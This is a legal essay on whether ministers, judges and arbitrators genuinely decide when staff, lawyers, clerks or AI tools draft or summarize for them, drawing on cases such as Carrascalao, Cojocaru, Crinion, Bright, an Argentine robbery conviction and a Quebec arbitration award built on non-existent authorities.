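A minister must do more when the statute tells him to consider particular documents. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a minister's power to protect sites of special significance to Aboriginal people. Before using that power, he had to consider a report and any representations attached to it. The Federal Court of Australia later set out the reasoning in *Tickner* at length in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017).

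Chief Justice Black noted that a declaration could seriously affect other people's interests, which explained why Parliament had wanted the decision made at the highest level. Because the minister had an explicit duty to consider the representations, the general rule that ministers needn't do everything personally did not apply. He held that to consider a document, a minister must direct an "active intellectual process" at it.

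His two colleagues seem to have disagreed about summaries. Justice Burchett thought staff could help the Minister identify the facts and arguments in the representations, as long as he then evaluated them himself. Justice Kiefel thought a summary alone could never be enough, because a minister who read only that would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations, when Parliament had required him to form his own.

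Suppose the bylaw required the licensing officer to consider the café owner's letter. On Burchett's approach, the assistant could report the owner's view that outdoor tables would make the street safer at night, along with her reasons. He could not just report that her argument was weak. On Kiefel's approach, the officer would have to read the letter. Burchett's rule is easier for a busy official to follow, but Kiefel was right that a summary usually contains some evaluation, even if its author tries to avoid it. An assistant who gives one argument a paragraph and another a clause is telling the officer which to take seriously.

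The *Carrascalao* judges sided with Burchett for powers like the one before them. They saw no legal bar to summaries that are accurate and sufficiently comprehensive, but named three limits:

- If a summary is materially deficient, a court may infer that the minister didn't make the decision properly.
- A summary may be unsuitable for an argument, as opposed to a claim of fact, because the argument can lose its force in the retelling.
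- If the staff's own paper tells the minister to consider the underlying documents himself, he can't ignore that advice and then rely on the summary.

### Two visas in 43 minutes

In the Douglas case, a 1996 ruling on the same heritage statute, judges relied on the time available to the Minister to determine whether he had considered the representations. Reading them would have taken some days, and he had only a few days at most. His adviser had read them but hadn't discussed them with him, and nothing showed that they had reached him. The adviser testified that the Minister normally read everything. The trial judge adjourned the case to let the Minister add evidence, but he added none. The appeal judges agreed that he had not considered the representations, and gave no weight to his written reasons.

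In *Carrascalao*, the judges used emails to reconstruct one evening almost minute by minute. Mr Carrascalao had lived in Australia for more than 41 years, since he was seven, and Mr Taulahi for about 25. Both had criminal records and past links to motorcycle gangs. The Minister for Immigration had already cancelled their visas once, but on 14 December 2016 a court set those cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release from detention.

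| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:15 pm | The court announces its decision. |
| 4:46 pm | Carrascalao's lawyer emails the Minister, asking him not to cancel the visa again. |
| 6:12 pm | Taulahi's lawyer does the same, but nobody in the relevant team sees the email until the next day. |
| 7:37 pm | The department emails the Minister's office about 370 pages on Carrascalao. |
| 7:43 pm | It sends about 330 pages on Taulahi. |
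| 7:49 pm | A member of the Minister's staff texts that he should "have it sorted in 40 min". |
| 8:08 pm | The department sends corrected papers on Carrascalao. |
| 8:18 pm | The Minister cancels Taulahi's visa. |
| 8:25 pm | The Minister cancels Carrascalao's visa. |

The judges allowed five minutes for printing the first batch of papers, which left the Minister at most 43 minutes for both cases. To read everything in that time, he would have had to read a page about every four seconds. The minimum the judges required was the department's two submissions and the two draft statements of reasons, which came to 41 pages. He could have read those at about a page a minute, but he also had to decide whether to open any of the 63 attachments, weigh up two cases, and fill in the forms by hand.

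The judges held that 43 minutes was not enough for the active intellectual process the law required. In their view, the Minister needed to take more care because of what was at stake for the men and their families, and because the statute reserved this power to him personally and gave the men no right to a hearing beforehand. Under the statute, if they later asked him to revoke the decision, they could argue only that they passed a character test, not that he should have shown leniency.

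He had relied on the department's summaries and his familiarity with the cases from the first cancellations. The judges gave this some weight, but those decisions were seven or eight months old and invalid, and he offered no evidence of what he remembered. The first time, he had also relied on secret information that he wasn't using now, so he needed to consider what difference its absence made.

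The Minister signed both statements of reasons without changing a word. Adopting a staff draft unaltered isn't itself a fault, but staff had repeatedly written that he had "noted", "considered" or "accepted" particular matters. The judges thought these verbs should describe real states of mind, and that forming so many would take considerable time. They acknowledged that the Minister might sincerely have believed he had fully considered everything. His belief couldn't settle whether he had, so an official can apparently rubber-stamp a decision without realizing it.

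The emails suggest that staff expected the Minister to cancel the visas. The day before the court ruled, an immigration inspector told the prison holding Taulahi that, if he won, they would probably cancel his visa again at once. The papers on each man gave the Minister four options to circle, but included draft reasons only for cancellation. The judges used the emails to show that the time pressure was self-imposed, and did not find that staff had made the decision for the Minister.

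The ruling is limited in two ways. The men had to prove their case with clear evidence, and the judges stressed that they were not saying whether the cancellations were right. The men relied on the phrase "proper, genuine and realistic consideration", but Australia's High Court had warned that demanding this can lead judges to review the merits. A test based on time reduces that risk, because a judge can apply it without a view on who should stay in Australia.

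The men lost on their other grounds. The Minister had not ignored Taulahi's late email in any legally relevant way, because nobody had a duty to watch those mailboxes after hours for material the Minister hadn't asked for. The judges also found no proof that he had given only lip service to the letters from Carrascalao's side. The letters were short, the department had summarized them, and Carrascalao didn't claim the summary was inaccurate or incomplete.

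Donnelly (2018) agrees that the Minister had not engaged with the cases as a whole, but finds it paradoxical that the judges then took some trouble to show that part of his justification reflected active thought. The criticism seems unfair about the letters, since a minister could read a few pages in the time available and still fail to consider the whole file. It is stronger about whether the Minister had considered acting without notice. The judges accepted that he had because his statement of reasons included a sentence to that effect, even though they had just declined to take similar sentences in the same document at face value.

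The result also depended on the Minister's silence. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in drawing conclusions against him. After 1941, an American court could not have heard the Minister testify about how he studied the file if the Government objected. In Australia a challenger can at least try to get such evidence. In 2019 the Federal Court of Australia heard an appeal by a Mr Chetcuti, who argued that the Minister had spent no more than 11 minutes on his visa. The judgment mentions that he could have sought, among other things, more documents about how and when the Minister decided, and subpoenas for the Minister or others to testify.

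In a later visa case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed a challenge to a decision that had taken the Minister about an hour, even though his reasons contained a number of errors. These cases don't set a general minimum time, since a short file takes less time to consider than a long one. The time spent is also better evidence that a minister failed to consider the material than that he considered it, because nobody can weigh 700 pages in 43 minutes, but a minister could spend all afternoon with them and still not consider them.

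### Ministers can't read everything

Governments have long objected that duties like these would bring administration to a halt. The courts have mostly replied that ministers don't have to read everything. Staff can gather and summarize evidence, and under *Carltona* they can make many of the decisions. Hughes conceded that when a legislature has reserved a decision to one person, that person's duty to consider the evidence might be "onerous", but he held that the duty was inseparable from the power.

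This is a good answer to a minister who wants to keep an important power without reading the file, but it is less helpful to one who wants to comply, because the rules on briefings create conflicting pressures. *Peko-Wallsend* gives staff a reason to include every fact that might be material, since one omission can invalidate the decision. After *Carrascalao*, the minister must find more time for a longer file, especially when staff say to consider all of it. Staff could drop that instruction and attach less, but they would then have to judge more strictly what is material, and the minister would rely on their choice without seeing what they had rejected.

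A practical compromise would be a short summary that gives both sides' arguments, quoted where possible, shows where to find the originals, and lists what the staff left out and why. With such a summary, the licensing officer would have found the bar next door in a minute or two. With hundreds of such decisions a week, even reading the summaries might be too much for one person. The legislature would then do better to let named officials decide openly, so that the café owner would at least know whose judgment she was getting.

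## Has a judge decided a case if someone else wrote the decision?

Ministers mostly get their drafts from their own staff. Judges can also take text from the lawyers who argue in front of them. Both sides often hand in written submissions, and the winner's will contain much of what a decision in the winner's favour needs to include. It is as if a neighbour who wanted the café's tables gone had sent the licensing officer a finished refusal letter. If the officer agrees with every word, it's not obvious why she should write another one.

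### 321 copied paragraphs

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth in a British Columbia hospital in 2001, after his mother's uterus ruptured. He and his mother sued the hospital, a nurse and three doctors. After a 30-day trial, the judge found all five liable and awarded about $4 million. His written reasons had 368 paragraphs. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of them almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without saying so. He wrote 40 himself, and the other seven mixed his words with theirs.

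The defendants appealed, and two of the three judges in the provincial Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It treated copying as a complaint about procedure, separate from whether the decision was correct. A court should ask whether a reasonable person who knew all the relevant circumstances would conclude that the judge had failed to put his mind to the evidence and the issues and decide them independently and impartially. Courts presume that he did both, and the party complaining needs strong evidence to show otherwise.

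Chief Justice McLachlin accepted that copying can be part of that evidence. The concern is that the copied reasons may be only the lawyer's, not that the judge is taking credit for the lawyer's prose. But a judge can borrow heavily to set out the facts, the law and the arguments, and still weigh everything himself. The trial judge had stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the damages that the plaintiffs asked for. He had also rejected some of their key submissions, which McLachlin took to show that he had considered the issues independently. *Licence to copy?*, in Canadian Lawyer, quotes her on this point.

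Rejecting part of a draft is good evidence that a judge used his own judgment, because it clearly shows him using an ability to reject that outsiders usually can't see. It is weaker evidence about the parts he kept, since he might have thought hard about the damages and pasted in the section on the nurse. The Court answered that his reasons, read as a whole, reached a conclusion on each of the main issues.

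The Court then considered whether those conclusions were right, and cleared four of the five defendants. The fifth, an obstetrician who had not properly told the mother about the risk of a rupture, remained liable. All the errors the Court found favoured the plaintiffs, whose text the judge had copied. This is weak evidence that he let their lawyers decide the case for him, because the defendants brought the appeal and had no reason to challenge mistakes in their own favour.

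### Similar copying, different results

In the same month, the English Court of Appeal dealt with a judge who had copied even more. A father and son named Crinion had lost over €2 million in trades with IG Markets, and each argued that he wasn't liable. The judge believed neither. He took the Word file of the closing submissions by IG's lawyer, edited it and issued it as his decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) reports that the Crinions traced 94 per cent of the decision's content to that file.

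The appeal judges harshly criticised the judge for basing his entire decision on one side's submissions in this way. Lord Justice Underhill called it "thoroughly bad practice" and said he had never seen it before. The court still dismissed the appeal, because the decision contained just enough of the judge's own material to suggest that he had engaged with the Crinions' arguments.

John Bright sued a Pennsylvania county, a city and several officials after a man on probation murdered his daughter. The trial judge dismissed the claims, but the defendants' lawyers had written the opinion explaining the ruling. In *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit compared the lawyers' draft with the published opinion and found that, apart from small edits to grammar and style, the judge had removed one sentence and added a section dismissing the claims against the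 murderer. The appeals court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back.

The U.S. Supreme Court had been much more lenient in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985). A woman applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme, and the hiring committee chose a man. The trial judge ruled that she had lost the job because of her sex, then asked her lawyers to draft detailed findings of fact. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the final findings were the judge's own.

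| Case | What the judge took | What the judge added | Could the loser answer the text? | Did the copying undo the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Much of the substance of the winner's proposed findings | An outline beforehand and substantial changes afterwards | Yes, at length | No |
| *Cojocaru* | 321 of 368 paragraphs | Final conclusions, new damages, some rejected submissions | Both sides had argued the issues at trial | No |
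| *Crinion* | 94 per cent of the content | A little on the losers' arguments | Both sides had argued the issues at trial | No, but only just |
| *Bright* | Almost the whole opinion | One deletion and one extra section | No | Yes |

Timing explains the different results in *Crinion* and *Bright* better than the percentage of copied text does. The difference in copying is small, and it's hard to believe that another few per cent would have caused the English judgment to be overturned. By Bright's account, which nobody rebutted, the judge had not yet received Bright's response to the motions when he indicated at a conference that he would dismiss the case. He asked the defendants to file a statement of their position, and they sent him a finished opinion. The opinion never appeared in the court's public record, and Bright had no chance to object to it.

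One especially troubling part of the draft dismissed Bright's state-law claims under a Pennsylvania statute about suing local government, although the defendants' motions had never argued that the statute barred them. The judge adopted that section with only minor changes of style. Bright therefore lost on a point he had no opportunity to answer and that the judge had apparently never heard argued.

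In *Anderson*, by contrast, the judge had already sent the lawyers a memorandum with his essential findings and told them to write a draft consistent with it. The city replied to the draft at length. The judge's final version differed considerably from the draft in organization and content, particularly on the questions that decided the case, including whether the men on the committee were biased.

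The Third Circuit could have settled Bright's case itself, because it had the power to review the dismissal without deferring to the trial judge. Instead it ordered that judge to examine the claims independently and, if he dismissed them again, to write an opinion explaining why. Bright might well have lost again for the same reasons, so the order makes sense only if a litigant is owed the trial judge's own judgment, even when someone else has reached the correct result.

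In *Chicopee*, one of the rulings that LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects, a lawyer for the winning side had also written the judge's opinion. The appeals court said that this would justify sending the case back for a second attempt, but it thought the patent in dispute was so clearly invalid that it ordered the judge to dismiss the claim instead. That saved time, and the losing side at least got a decision from judges who had considered the matter.

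### Deciding before asking for a draft

According to LLRX, courts and scholars have seen it as a sign of independent judgment when a judge announces the decision before asking a party for a draft. In *Anderson*, however, the lower appeals court criticized the judge for asking for findings only after he had told the plaintiff that she had won.

Both views have some merit. If the judge asks for a draft before deciding, a persuasive one may make up her mind for her. If she asks afterwards, she has chosen the winner herself, but lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate or supply reasons she never had. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court acknowledged the danger of asking afterwards and still upheld the findings.

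A judge can avoid most of both problems by announcing her reasons with the result. In *Clifford v. Klein*, a Maine case in LLRX's collection, the judge announced only the winner, and asked only that side's lawyer for findings without indicating his rationale. The evidence was long and partly conflicting, and the lawyer's draft accepted some testimony and rejected the rest. The appeal court thought it highly unlikely that the lawyer had seen the evidence exactly as the judge had, so it set the decision aside and told the judge to review the evidence again and make proper findings.

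In the café case, the officer might tell the neighbour's lawyer, "I'm refusing the permit. Please write it up." The lawyer doesn't know whether the officer was worried about wheelchairs or about last summer's complaints, and will probably include both. If the officer signs, nobody else can be sure which one mattered, and perhaps she can't either. If she had written, "I'm refusing because wheelchairs couldn't pass, and I don't rely on the complaints," the lawyer would have much less room to invent her reasons.

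The Massachusetts court in *Cormier v. Carty* explained that its rule on findings was partly meant to improve decisions by making judges set out their reasoning as they decide. Findings that a lawyer prepares later can't have that effect, even if the judge reads them carefully, because the judge has already decided. They also do less to reassure the parties that the judge considered their claims, or to help an appeal court see what the decision was based on.

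### Are findings different from opinions?

The Third Circuit also distinguished *Anderson* by the kind of text involved. Findings of fact record what happened, while an opinion, in the court's view, explains why the judge reached the result and is "tangible proof" that she wrestled with the parties' arguments. The court would therefore accept adopted findings if they reflected the judge's independent judgment, but not an adopted opinion.

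The distinction is weaker than it looks. The finding that the men on the hiring committee were biased practically decided the schoolteacher's case, and reaching it meant deciding which witnesses to believe and what to infer from their conduct. A judge who let a lawyer make those decisions would have delegated more judgment than one who copied a page explaining a familiar legal rule. The Third Circuit's objection to the procedure was stronger, because the judge had asked only one side for a draft and Bright could not reply.

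Appeal courts also defer more to findings of fact than to legal conclusions. Under *Anderson*, an appeal court must leave a trial judge's finding alone if it is plausible in light of the whole record, even if the appeal judges would have weighed the evidence differently. They must defer even more when the finding depends on whether a witness was telling the truth, because the trial judge saw the witness and they didn't. That reason for deferring is much weaker if a lawyer wrote the finding and the judge never compared it with what she saw.

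Judges have disagreed on how closely to review copied findings. In *Flowers v. Crouch-Walker*, a 1977 ruling that LLRX excerpts, a federal appeals court favoured a more critical review of findings that were "not the original product of a disinterested mind". Eight years later, *Anderson* held that even word-for-word copies are the court's own findings and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. A Connecticut court also declined to give copied findings less weight, because a conscientious appeal court will check them against the record anyway.

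The rule in *Flowers* follows more closely from the reason for deference. The *Anderson* rule is easier to apply, because appeal judges don't have to investigate who wrote what before they know how closely to review the findings. It also avoids punishing a party because the judge liked its draft. It is weaker in close cases, where the outcome of an appeal may depend on how much the appeal judges defer to the finding.

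### What editing proves

In *Andre v. Bendix*, a trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typing errors. He also kept references to numbered "Facts" from a separate document that he hadn't adopted, so they pointed to nothing in his decision. The winner defended him by listing about 94 changes he had made to her brief, mostly deletions ranging from a few words to a few sentences.

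According to LLRX's extract, the appeals court concluded that the judge had at least read the brief. (In an earlier case, it had cancelled an order because a judge signed findings he hadn't read.) But it agreed with Bendix that there should be a new trial, because the findings were inadequate.

Some edits show more judgment than others. Correcting a spelling mistake requires reading the sentence, while cutting an exaggerated claim requires at least some view of the evidence. The judge in *Cojocaru* went further than either by refusing some of what the plaintiffs wanted. Counting changes is therefore a poor way for a court to tell whether he judged the case, because a single refusal on a disputed point is stronger evidence of that than dozens of corrected typos.

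When one side is simply right, the test can make a judge who agrees with everything the winner argued look less independent than a colleague who accepted most of it and disputed a detail. In one of the New York cases in LLRX's collection, the appeal court thought it more likely that the trial judge had evaluated the record for himself and agreed with the proposed findings. In a passage that BC Injury Law reproduces in *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying"*, McLachlin wrote that adopting one party's submissions or draft order may be uncontroversial where the issues are very clear. In complex cases with disputed facts, she thought the best practice was for judges to discuss the issues, the evidence and their conclusions in their own words.

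Copying is also a clue that courts can find only if they have another text to compare with the decision. Bright mentioned the copying in one footnote of his brief, and the appeals judges learned what had happened because they followed up on that footnote and asked the defendants' lawyers for the draft. In a Georgia case, *Cuyler v. Allstate*, the loser left a hearing transcript out of the appeal record and had no other evidence that the judge had acted improperly, so the court presumed that he hadn't. If the Crinions' judge had paraphrased the lawyer's brief instead of pasting it, their comparison would have found very little, even if he had thought about the case no harder.

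### What the loser needs to hear

Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the judges in the *Crinion* appeal, thought the main harm was to the losing party. He said the principal function of written reasons is arguably to tell the unsuccessful party why they lost. The winner's submissions can't easily do that, because their author had no duty to take the loser's best points seriously. In his view, even a party with a hopeless case is entitled to the respect that proper reasons show.

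A judge can breach this duty without breaching the duty to decide independently. Suppose the judge in the Crinions' case had tested all their arguments, rejected them for good reasons, and then pasted in IG's submissions because he was tired. He would have judged the case himself, but the Crinions would still not know how he had answered their arguments. A judge who let a colleague choose the winner, then wrote a considerate response to the loser's arguments, would breach only the duty to decide independently.

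American judges have made a related objection to adopting a whole brief. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, the trial judge accepted the reasons in the accounting firm's briefs without writing his own. The appeals court complained that this concealed which arguments had persuaded him and why he had rejected the contrary ones. A lawyer can sensibly offer five arguments in the hope that one works. If the judge adopts all five, the loser has to attack each of them on appeal, including any the judge thought weak.

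Copying from both sides doesn't necessarily help. In the Alberta case *Chang*, which ABlawg (2012) discusses, the judge compiled his reasons from passages in both parties' written arguments. He included no meaningful discussion of the conflicting evidence or of the competing arguments about whether there had been excessive delay, so readers couldn't tell how he got from the arguments to the result.

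Some judges think a judge who copies should at least say so. Lord Justice Longmore wanted judges to properly acknowledge anything substantial they copied, set out the loser's case and give reasons for rejecting it. According to New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), judges who acknowledge the source may use a lawyer's submissions even for the reasoning that settles the case, as long as they make clear that they have considered the other side and used their own judgment. Chong, in *Justice Shortchanged*, thinks a losing litigant would be justifiably indignant at a largely copied decision whether or not the judge named the source. He seems right that naming the source can't make up for a judge's failure to think about the case. But it does let the loser discover the copying without comparing two documents line by line.

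UK Human Rights Blog discusses the *Crinion* ruling alongside the case of a master's student at Queen Mary in London, who tried to overturn a finding of plagiarism. He failed because his work did not make clear where quotation ended and his own writing began. He fared worse than the judge who had copied 94 per cent of his judgment, but the difference is less unfair than it sounds. A student has to write an essay personally because it is meant to show what the student can do. A litigant needs the judge to decide the dispute and explain the result, and a borrowed paragraph can serve that purpose if the judge has tested it and agrees with it.

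The cost of copying may also fall on the parties. A comment from the University of Calgary's law faculty, discussed in York University's article, objects that lawyers who write briefs for judges to paste are doing public work at their clients' expense. York University replies that winners can recover the extra cost in the usual way, and that making judges write everything from scratch would cause longer delays. The usual way is an order against the loser, so a losing party like Crinion would pay for the text that explains why they lost. The point about delay is stronger, because a litigant may reasonably prefer a partly copied decision this month to a better-written one next year.

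### When the draft comes from a law clerk

Law clerks are lawyers, often recent graduates, who work for a judge and have no client in the case. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) writes that they anonymously draft the vast majority of American judicial opinions. He compares the judge to a master painter who manages the apprentices' work and then signs it. He calls the results "ratified rationalizations", justifications that someone else wrote and the judge then officially endorsed.

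If copying were a problem only because the judge hadn't written the text, judges' use of clerks' drafts would be a far bigger scandal than anything in *Crinion*. Courts accept the practice partly because a clerk doesn't benefit from either side winning, so the complaints about "partisan" briefs in *DiLeo* and the missing "disinterested mind" in *Flowers* don't apply. But a judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading it is still rubber-stamping it, even if the draft is neutral.

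Re's scheme for AI help in appeals is also useful for thinking about clerks. He separates the result of a case, the legal rule it sets and the opinion that justifies them. A judge can handle each one alone, take guidance on it or delegate it. A judge who chooses the result and the rule but has a clerk write the opinion has delegated only the opinion. If she lets the clerk choose the winner, she has delegated the result, even if she writes the opinion herself.

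The divisions are less tidy in practice, as Re acknowledges, because choosing a result limits which opinions the judge can issue, and writing the opinion can change the result. When a case sets a precedent, the wording of the opinion may also define the rule. Suppose a judge tells her clerk that a landlord should lose because he gave too little notice. The clerk writes that notice is too short if the tenant "could not reasonably have found another home". The judge had only this landlord in mind, but the phrase may govern thousands of later tenancies. If she approves the opinion without considering that phrase, the clerk has made that part of the rule.

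The parties usually can't tell whether the judge did stop at it. They have copies of each other's submissions, but not the clerk's first draft, the judge's comments on it or a record of who suggested what. Courts have therefore developed fairly detailed law on text from the parties, which they can trace, while drafting by clerks, which is more common, remains mostly a matter of trust. This is probably tolerable when a judge and clerk discuss a case in person every day, but it's less reassuring when a judge has more drafts than she has time to discuss.

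Clerks have also changed the work in ways that are noticeable only across many cases. Re reports that US Supreme Court justices with clerks and laptops have tended to produce longer, more similar opinions with more citations. He writes that judges in earlier times tended to be more personally responsible for their opinions. Longer and better-referenced opinions may be an improvement, but they make it harder to infer from an opinion's quality how much attention the judge gave the case.

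### "The opinion won't write"

Judges sometimes settle on a result, start to explain it and find that they can't. They say that the opinion "won't write", an expression Re takes from the American appeals judge Richard Posner. Roger Traynor, of California's Supreme Court, said in 1957 that he had found no better test for the solution of a case than putting it into writing, which he called "thinking at its hardest".

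In the café case, the officer feels strongly that the tables shouldn't be allowed. She writes that they would leave only 1.8 metres. Under the bylaw, the question is whether they would obstruct people unreasonably, so she has to explain why 1.8 metres is too little here. She starts a sentence about crowds, then remembers that the street is quiet. She turns to the complaints, opens them to check the dates, and finds that one was about the bar. She has no other reasons to give, and she may well grant the permit. She noticed that her conclusion needed a step she couldn't supply only when she tried to write down her reasoning.

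If the assistant writes the letter, he meets the same gap. He might tell the officer, "I can't find a good reason why 1.8 metres isn't enough." Then the test has worked, although she wrote nothing. Or he might cover the gap with a smooth phrase such as "having regard to all the circumstances", and she may never learn that it was there.

This is another reason to treat clerks and lawyers differently. A good clerk can tell the judge that her reasoning doesn't hold up when written out, and some do. The winner's lawyer has every reason not to, because his job is to make his client's argument read well. A judge who leaves the writing to him completely loses the chance to test her reasoning by writing it out, even if he is scrupulously honest about the facts.

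Re worries that AI drafting will weaken the test further, because a tool that can write a plausible opinion for almost any view will make fewer results look like dead ends. He also values the friction between judges and clerks who have stubborn styles and views of their own, which a judge would lose with a more compliant drafter.

The argument has limits, even for judges who write everything themselves. Judges can write full reasons for many wrong results. When an appeal court splits, one judge explains why the plaintiff wins and another explains why she loses. In the *Cojocaru* litigation, the provincial judges wrote full reasons for opposite answers on whether the copying mattered. Writing can show a judge that a conclusion has no support, but it helps much less in choosing between two conclusions that each have decent support, and judgment matters most in those cases.

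A judge who writes early may also get attached to what she has written. Some American courts draft opinions after oral argument, while others draft them before. An early draft may reveal a gap that the judge can ask the lawyers about at oral argument. But she may also want to defend the draft, and so listen to the side it rules against mainly for objections she has already answered.

Judges do not always need to write in order to decide. Courts decide many matters with no explanation or only a few technical words. In England and the countries that adopted its common law, rulings were almost entirely oral until recent centuries, when printing became widespread, but those judges still decided their cases. A judge can test a conclusion by explaining it aloud, answering a sceptical colleague or trying to state the other side's case. A judge who does these things and then has a clerk write the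 opinion may have thought harder than one who drafts alone in a hurry.

McLachlin similarly thought that writing reasons in their own words helps judges think through the issues, but she would not set a decision aside merely because the judge hadn't done so. An appeal court would need evidence that the judge hadn't considered the case, and a lack of original prose is only one piece of that evidence.

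Delegated drafting seems safest when the judge writes the difficult part first. Half a page could be enough if it gives the result, the reason that decides it, the losing side's best argument and the answer to that argument. The judge in the schoolteacher's case did something like this when he sent the lawyers his essential findings before they began drafting. A judge who can't write that half page should probably not delegate the rest. Once it is written, a clerk could expand it to thirty pages, and anyone checking the draft could compare it with what the judge wrote.

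## What have courts said about judges and arbitrators who used AI?

The losing party usually can't see a chatbot's draft, so they can't compare the decision with it, as the Crinions did with their opponent's submissions. In the best-known AI cases, people discovered the AI use from traces such as a stray line of chat or a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Courts have disagreed about what these traces show about who judged the case.

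### A chatbot's reply in a conviction

In November 2023, someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. In June 2025, a judge sitting alone convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The evidence came mainly from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer had watched the recordings and recognized the man and his grey Renault, and an expert had compared the images with photographs of both. The defence asked the judge to exclude this evidence, saying it had never seen proper records of how the police obtained the recordings and that the date on the expert's report was not the date it had been given for the examination.

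The judge rejected both objections in section IV of his written decision. Just above that section was a line he evidently hadn't meant to include. In English it reads, "Here is section IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) hadn't complained about the line. The appeal judges at the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel came across it while looking up how the trial judge had dealt with the objections. In October 2025 they annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial.

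Chubut's court rules allow judges to use generative AI, so the use alone didn't void the conviction. Judge Zacchino was troubled that nobody could tell whether the trial judge had settled the objections himself and asked the program to tidy his text, or had typed in the facts and let the program work out the answer. Judge Estefanía thought the circumstances suggested that the trial judge had probably delegated the decision. The third judge, Dal Verme, called it a concrete risk.

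The section contained other clues. It ended by saying that the judge had accepted the evidence as valid for the assessment he "developed in the following pages". Estefanía thought this suggested that he had weighed the evidence first and then asked whether he could use it. Zacchino pointed out in a footnote that the section described the recordings as "presented and played", although the prosecution had never played them at the trial. A program could easily have added that phrase, since recordings are usually played, but the judge could also have written it himself. He had sat through the trial, so he should have noticed the mistake if he read the section carefully.

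Some evidence also favoured him. He had announced his verdict aloud at the end of the trial, before issuing the written reasons, and had briefly mentioned both objections. That suggests he had at least reached a result before the program produced the final text. The word "re-edited" also implies an earlier version, though the program may have written that one too.

### What the higher court required

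The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The ruling rests on the province's code of criminal procedure, which allows a court to annul a decision only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The high court held that neither the use of a tool nor the inability to reconstruct how the judge produced the text proved that the tool had replaced his deliberation.

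The high court also reasoned more broadly that a judge doesn't have to account for the materials he used or discarded, because courts review the reasons he states and his deliberation is secret. It put technological tools in the same category as legal commentary, precedents and academic exchanges, all of which a judge may consult while deciding.

The high court sent the case back to the appeal court without deciding whether the conviction was right. Different judges there are to deal with the defence's original objections, including the complaint that nobody played the recordings at the trial.

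For the appeal court, it was enough that the judge had probably delegated the decision, or might have, and that nobody could check. The high court required proof of a real injury before it would annul. Its standard resembles the presumption in *Cojocaru* that a judge has done his job, but Canada's Supreme Court was willing to compare the decision with the text it came from, while Chubut's high court treated how the judge reached the decision as almost entirely private.

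The high court was right to reject uncertainty as a sufficient reason for a new trial. If the judge had written section IV himself and had the program remove the citations, he would have delegated hardly anything. But the court's approach makes the ban on delegation very difficult to enforce. The court requires human control to be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but says that nobody may examine how the judge worked. A convicted man would have to prove that a machine replaced the judge's reasoning, when all the evidence may be on the judge's computer.

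The appeal court's approach has a different weakness. In practice, it would mostly catch judges who carelessly leave evidence of their AI use. Estefanía came close to admitting this when she wrote that the court would never have discovered the use of AI if the line hadn't been there. A judge who let a chatbot decide everything and then deleted that line would not have been caught. As a solution, she held that transparency and supervision oblige judges to disclose in the decision what help they got from AI, but none of the court rules she quotes expressly requires this.

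Courts can weigh the clues in the text without seeing the prompt. Section IV did answer the defence's objections, well or not, by stating that the defence had not shown how the missing records or the later date had harmed its case. The false statement that the recordings had been played weighs the other way. The high court didn't mention that statement, although it appears in the stated reasons, which the high court said courts should review.

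The trial judge may still face consequences. The appeal court also sent its ruling to the high court, which supervises the province's judges. The high court confirmed that following the AI rules is one of a judge's duties, but in its view a judge can breach them without making the decision invalid.

### The arbitrator whose authorities didn't exist

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties choose and agree to obey. On 22 April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*. Mondaq's *Quand l'IA « invente » le droit* describes the ruling as one of the first published Canadian decisions on the subject.

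A care centre called Osman claimed $1,225,000 for places it had provided between 2019 and 2021. Its agreement with the health authorities set a strict 90-day limit for submitting a dispute, and Osman gave notice three years after this one arose. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. To show that such a deadline was valid, he cited an article that nobody could find and five decisions, of which four didn't exist and the fifth was irrelevant.

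Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* adds that neither side had cited these authorities in the arbitration and that the arbitrator cited no others to support his legal reasoning. The award cited real cases only where he summarized the parties' positions.

The losing side attacked the award on two grounds. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the first, that the award violated public policy, because a Quebec court can't intervene merely because an arbitrator got the law wrong. He accepted the second, that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure. The parties had picked this arbitrator for his own expertise and were entitled to his personal judgment. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language commentary, *人工智能“幻觉”导致仲裁裁决撤销*, Sheehan also argued that arbitrators must give reasons, partly because writing them tests their thinking, that they must keep their deliberations secret, and that the rule against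 sub-delegation applies to them too.

Sheehan found, on the preponderance of the evidence, that the arbitrator's authority had been delegated and that he had "abdicated his role of reviewing the result". The invented cases are almost conclusive evidence that the arbitrator did not review the result, because anyone who looked them up would have found the problem in minutes. They are much weaker evidence that he delegated the decision that the claim was late. With a 90-day limit and a three-year delay, he could well have reached that conclusion from the contract and asked a chatbot for supporting cases afterwards.

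A comment posted under the arbitrator's name gives roughly this account. It appears below *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), an article on the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc. It says that he wrote the whole award alone, that his reasoning was complete in itself, and that the references came later. It also says that his duty of restraint had kept him from correcting the incomplete premises on which the court relied.

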